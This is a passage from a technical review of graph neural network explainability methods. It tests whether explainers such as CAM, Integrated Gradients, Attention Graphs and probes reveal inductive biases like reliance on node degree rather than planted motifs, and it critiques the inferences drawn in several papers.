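| BA-2Motifs, GESN | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| BA-2Motifs, GIN | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| BA-2Motifs, GraphConv | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| GridHouse, GESN | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| GridHouse, GIN | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
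| GridHouse, GraphConv | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The result for GESN is convincing, since both explainers indicate the degree rule on all three datasets. Fontanesi and colleagues' conclusion that the convolutional networks are biased towards the motif rule is less certain. The two explainers give conflicting results for the same trained network in four of the six convolutional rows, and in a fifth, GraphConv on BA-2Motifs, both indicate the degree rule. Fontanesi and colleagues suspect that gradients are biased towards high-degree nodes when the features carry no information.

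A fourth dataset, HouseColors, served as a check. Its classes differ in the colour of a house and have the same range of average degrees, so the degree rule can't solve it. For all three networks, the attributions from both explainers matched the motif, with scores of at least 0.947. This doesn't prove that the networks recognised the shape of a house, because if the two colours occur mainly in houses, the explainers would highlight the same nodes for a network that counted colours and ignored edges.

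On benchmarks with planted motifs, an explainer therefore scores only around 0.8 against the motif when it correctly shows that the network uses node degree.

### What identical features make visible

These node scores are the strongest evidence that token-like attributions can expose a structural bias. All nodes start with the same features, so a GNN that ignored its edges would give every node in a graph the same vector and the same score. Any difference between the scores must therefore come from the edges. In the earlier star example, the features differed too, so they could have caused the differences in score.

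Words in a sentence have different features, so the argument doesn't carry over to text. The scores also don't identify which edge brought the information to a node, or in which layer. CAM scores final node vectors, so it gives the score to the node where information ends up, which may be several steps from where it started. It is therefore not strictly a token attribution.

### The number of layers and the size of the weights

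Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *Relating explanations with the inductive biases of Deep Graph Networks*, varied the number of message-passing layers from one to five. They added Principal Neighbourhood Aggregation (PNA), which combines the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of the messages and scales them by the node's degree. They kept every configuration with cross-validation accuracy above 90% and averaged the plausibility of its CAM scores. Each cell shows the result for the motif, then for the degree rule, on BA-2Motifs.

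| Network | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 0.78, 1.00 | 0.83, 0.74 | 0.92, 0.80 | 0.95, 0.69 | 0.96, 0.61 |
| GraphConv | 0.78, 1.00 | 0.83, 0.96 | 0.92, 0.81 | 0.95, 0.70 | 0.95, 0.67 |
| PNA | 0.77, 1.00 | 0.78, 0.99 | 0.77, 0.98 | 0.78, 0.96 | 0.77, 0.97 |

GIN switches to the motif at two layers and GraphConv at three, and the same happens on the other two datasets. PNA stays with the degree rule at every depth, probably because its scaling supplies the degree directly. GESN also stays with the degree rule (0.78 and 1.00). It runs for up to 50 iterations, but its weights are set so that a node's influence shrinks with every step. If the influence halves at each step, a node five steps away has about 3% of its original influence.

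The first column doesn't show a preference, because when all features are identical, one layer can compute only a function of a node's degree. The column does provide a baseline, since it shows that a rule using only degree scores about 0.78 against the motif. PNA never scores higher than that on this dataset.

A high score for the motif could also come from more than one rule. After two layers, a node's vector depends on its own degree and those of its neighbours. Random trees have many leaves, and most motif nodes aren't next to one. A network that relied on nodes with no leaf neighbours would therefore highlight much of the motif without detecting the house shape. Distinguishing these rules requires a third ground truth, or graphs on which they give different answers.

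Training can also matter. Among two-layer GINs on BA-2Motifs, those with a small total weight norm matched the degree rule better, and those with a large norm matched the motif better. One-layer GINs showed no such shift. Fontanesi and colleagues suggest that a two-layer network with small weights behaves more like a one-layer network. This would be an implicit bias, because the architecture and data are the same. But the models also differed in learning rate, weight decay and number of units per layer, and more units tend to increase the total norm, so changing only the weight decay would be a cleaner test.

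### Node scores and centrality

A ground truth marks each node as relevant or irrelevant, and someone has to think of the rule first. Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Explanations of Deep Graph Networks Through Node Centrality and Connectivity*, instead compared the scores with two standard measures from network science. Katz centrality adds up all the walks to a node, with longer ones counting less:

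$$k=\sum_{t\ge1}\alpha^t A^t\mathbf 1$$

where $\alpha$ is a small positive number and $\mathbf 1$ a vector of ones. It is high for nodes with many well-connected neighbours. The Fiedler vector is the eigenvector for the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian $D-A$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees. Its signs divide a graph into two loosely connected parts. For the chain Nobody – liked – film – the, it is (0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65), which splits the sentence between "liked" and "film".

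Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2025), in *Exposing Inductive Biases of Deep Graph Networks through Explainable AI*, compare a model's explanations with Katz centrality and the Fiedler vector using the average Pearson correlation over graphs. They say they used CAM because its explanations were more stable than those from GNNExplainer or Integrated Gradients. Recursive networks aligned better with Katz centrality and convolutional networks with the Fiedler vector. They interpret this as recursive networks tending towards low-order structures, such as single well-connected nodes, and convolutional networks towards high-order structures, such as whole subgraphs.

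The link between GESN and Katz centrality follows almost directly from the equations. Take one unit per node, a constant input $b$ and a recursive weight $\theta$, and leave out the nonlinearity. The node values then settle at

$$h=b\,\mathbf 1+\theta A h=b\sum_{t\ge0}\theta^tA^t\mathbf 1$$

With $\theta=\alpha$, this equals $b(\mathbf 1+k)$, so the correlation with Katz centrality is perfect for positive $b$. A real GESN has many units and a nonlinearity, but we should still expect some alignment whatever the task.

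The division into recursive and convolutional networks is less well supported. PNA is convolutional and still used degree at every depth. GESN differs from the others in its untrained weights and shrinking influence as well as its recursion, so comparing it with GIN can't show which of these is responsible. A trained recursive network would help separate their effects. The Fiedler vector's sign is arbitrary, since multiplying the vector by −1 gives an equally valid eigenvector, so the correlation is meaningful only if the analysis accounts for this.

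### Node scores as frequencies

Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging XAI and Spectral Analysis to Investigate the Inductive Biases*, extended the comparison from two measures to a whole spectrum. Each eigenvector $u_i$ of the Laplacian is a pattern of values over the nodes, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the pattern's frequency. A list of node scores $s$ is a mixture of these patterns, with

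$$\sum_{(u,v)\in E}(s_u-s_v)^2=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(u_i\cdot s)^2$$

Scores that barely change from a node to its neighbours have low frequencies, and scores that jump have high ones. On the four-word chain, the frequencies are 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41. Here are two possible explanations:

| Scores for Nobody, liked, film, the | Sum of squared differences across edges | Correlation with the Fiedler vector |
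|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 3 | 0.38 |

Both highlight two words, but the first highlights a connected phrase and the second two separate words.

On the synthetic benchmarks, Fontanesi and colleagues found Katz centrality at the high end of the spectrum and the Fiedler vector at the low end. Networks whose explanations had high frequencies relied on low-order connectivity, while those with low frequencies recognised larger structures. On chemical benchmarks, the networks were spread along a continuum instead of forming two groups. This analysis improves on the earlier comparisons because it needs no known rule and applies to real molecules.

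However, the frequency of a network's attributions doesn't identify the rule behind them, because the same rule can produce different frequencies on different graphs. In a star of four nodes, the degrees 1, 1, 1 and 3, after subtracting their mean, are exactly the highest-frequency pattern. Random trees contain many star-like hubs, which helps explain why degree-based scores have high frequencies there. In a graph with one dense region and one sparse region, degrees change slowly from node to node, so the same degree rule would produce low frequencies. Comparing networks on the same graphs is therefore safer than comparing results across datasets.

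The architecture doesn't completely determine the frequencies either. *Graph Neural Networks Are More Than Filters* reports that GNNs can produce outputs with diverse frequencies even when the input lacks some of them.

### Attention Graphs

Attention offers another way to compare architectures, because the model computes a weight for every pair of nodes that can exchange information. El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, used one transformer design with four kinds of attention:

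| Variant | Which nodes can a node attend to? | What sets the weights? | Similar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed local | its neighbours | the degrees | GCN |
| Learned local | its neighbours | the node vectors | GAT |
| Biased global | all nodes | the node vectors, plus a bonus for nearby nodes | Graphormer |
| Free global | all nodes | the node vectors alone | ordinary transformer |

A network with several layers and attention heads produces many attention matrices for each input. El and colleagues average the heads in each layer, because the heads' weights were positively correlated, and then multiply the layers' averaged matrices to get a single matrix, the Attention Graph. For two layers, this is $\mathbb A_2\mathbb A_1$. If node $i$ gives node $j$ a weight of 0.5 in the second layer, and $j$ gives node $k$ a weight of 0.8 in the first, the path through $j$ adds 0.4 to $i$'s combined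 attention to $k$.

They compare it with the input graph by keeping its largest entries, roughly as many as the graph has edges, and computing the F1 score. The table shows five of the seven datasets for two layers and two heads. The chance level is the share of node pairs that have an edge, which is about the F1 score that randomly chosen pairs would get.

| Dataset | F1 by chance | F1, biased global | F1, free global | Accuracy, biased global | Accuracy, free global |
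|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.1% | 37.9% | 0.3% | 86% | 69% |
| Squirrel | 0.8% | 50.1% | 0.5% | 44% | 36% |
| Cornell | 0.9% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 62% | 70% |
| Texas | 1.0% | 47.1% | 3.0% | 75% | 77% |
| Wisconsin | 0.8% | 41.1% | 1.5% | 78% | 81% |

El and colleagues conclude that a transformer free to choose its own links doesn't recover the input graph. An F1 near chance is to be expected, because the equation for the free variant contains no edges and the network could infer them only from the node features. The low F1 therefore isn't evidence that the network was given the graph and didn't use it. The free variant is in effect a run without edges, so the 17-point accuracy gap on Cora shows that the graph is useful there.

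El and colleagues also conclude that networks with different information flow can reach similar accuracy on heterophilic graphs. This fits the results on Texas and Wisconsin, where the accuracies differ by less than the variation between runs, but not those on Squirrel, which is also heterophilic. In the biased variant, nodes attended strongly to themselves, which suggests that the network relied on each node's own features. In the free variant, nearly all nodes attended to the same few "reference nodes", and El and colleagues hypothesise that the network classifies nodes by comparing them with these.

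### Attention as evidence of contribution

The objection to both interpretations is that attention weights need not measure contribution. In the networks of El and colleagues, a layer computes

$$h_i'=\mathrm{FFN}\Big(h_i+\sum_j a_{ij}V_j\Big)$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $V_j$ the vector that node $j$ sends and FFN a small neural network. The Attention Graph keeps only $a_{ij}$. It leaves out the size and direction of $V_j$, so two nodes with weights of 0.4 and opposite vectors look important even though they cancel out. It leaves out the node's own vector $h_i$, which passes through the layer whatever the attention weights are. And it leaves out the FFN, which can amplify one part of the sum and discard another. El and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss nonlinear interactions and that merging heads and layers may oversimplify.

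If every node gives the same weights to the same reference nodes, the weighted sum is the same vector for all of them, so any difference between their predictions has to come from $h_i$. The most visible pattern in the Attention Graph would then contribute nothing to separating the classes. However, small differences in the weights could still encode a comparison like the one proposed. Blocking attention to the reference nodes and measuring the change in accuracy would help determine whether they do.

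Attention weights are good evidence only of where information could not have come from. If the combined weight from one node to another is exactly zero in every head, no information passed from the first to the second through attention. Any further conclusion requires measuring the size of the messages or intervening.

### Feature profiles and probes

In *GRAFT*, Sahoo and Mishra (2026) combine many feature attributions into a profile for each class. They choose ten nodes with varied internal vectors, apply Integrated Gradients to each, and average the absolute scores. To test the profiles, they gave an artificial feature to 95% of the nodes in one class and 5% of the others, then trained new networks. The feature ranked first in 9 of 11 combinations of dataset and architecture, and in the top three in the other two. Counting which features are common in the class would also have found it,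 as they concede, so the test doesn't separate the model's bias from a pattern in the data.

GRAFT does not score edges. On Squirrel, at least three of four architectures agreed on only 4% of a class's top features, which Sahoo and Mishra take as a sign that structure dominates the classification. This inference is weak because the networks may just have learned little. A GraphSAGE was about 32% accurate on this five-class dataset. Consistency between runs can also mislead. The GINs on Squirrel had identical top features in all five runs, but their accuracy with only these features was 20%, the same as always predicting one class.

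Probing examines the network's hidden vectors instead of its inputs. In *Do Graph Neural Network States Contain Graph Properties?*, Pelletreau-Duris, van Bakel and Cochez (2024) trained linear models to predict properties of a graph from these vectors and measured the share of variance explained, $R^2$. On their version of GridHouse, the number of squares (four-node cycles) had the highest $R^2$, and they concluded that the networks use this count to solve the task.

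The count in the earlier table suggests that the probe may have found the degree rule rather than a count of squares. A house has one square, a grid has four, and both together have five, while the surplus of edges over nodes is 1, 3 and 5. If half the graphs have both motifs and the rest are split evenly, the surplus alone predicts the number of squares with an $R^2$ of 0.93. A GIN can compute this surplus from the degrees in one layer, but it can't count squares in general, because the Weisfeiler–Leman limit keeps it from telling a ring of eight identical nodes (no squares) from two rings of four (two squares).

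On ClinTox, a dataset of toxic and non-toxic molecules, average degree had the highest $R^2$. Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues relate this to the chemistry of atoms with many bonds. But the average degree of a connected molecule with $n$ atoms and $r$ independent rings is $2+2(r-1)/n$, so the probe may just as well reflect the molecule's size and number of rings. A probe also shows only that information is present. Testing whether the network uses it requires changing the hidden vector along the direction the probe found and checking whether the prediction changes.

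### Data, model or explainer

A pattern across many attributions can come from the data, the model or the explainer. High scores for well-connected nodes may mean that the important nodes in this dataset have many neighbours, that the network is biased towards using degree, or that the method gives such nodes high scores in any network. The last possibility is clear in the Pisa results, where Integrated Gradients pointed to degree and CAM to the grid for the same GIN on BA2grid. Gradients can also affect a frequency analysis, since *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* finds that they introduce a pervasive spectral bias.

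To separate the three, one changes one of them at a time:

| Possible source | What to change | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Data | the type of graph, or how strongly the candidate rules agree | architecture, training procedure and explainer |
| Model | one part of the architecture, such as depth or aggregation, with several training seeds | graphs and explainer |
| Explainer | the attribution method, including one that removes parts of the graph | graphs and trained weights |

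Repeating the attributions with random weights shows how much of the pattern exists before training. Running the explainer on a network built by hand to follow a known rule shows whether the explainer can recover that rule. For example, a one-layer network that sums $d_v-2$ over all nodes solves all three of the Pisa tasks with identical features, and its CAM scores should rank the nodes exactly by degree.

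The data are the hardest to control, because a dataset may allow rules that nobody has thought of. *A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks* (Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues, 2025) uses Weisfeiler–Leman colouring to generate new test sets. *Explainability in Deep Graph Networks* (Fontanesi, 2026) treats analysing inductive biases and building better benchmarks as two parts of one problem.

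Once two candidate rules are known, a test that uses no explainer can distinguish them. Adding four random edges to a tree from BA2grid gives it the same average degree as a graph of the same size that consists of a tree with a grid attached, but almost never creates a grid. A network that follows the degree rule should put the new graph in the grid class, while one that relies on the grid itself should not. Kumar and Ramaswamy used the same method with their scattered colours. If the network's answers agree with its attributions, the evidence for the inferred bias no longer comes from the explainer alone.
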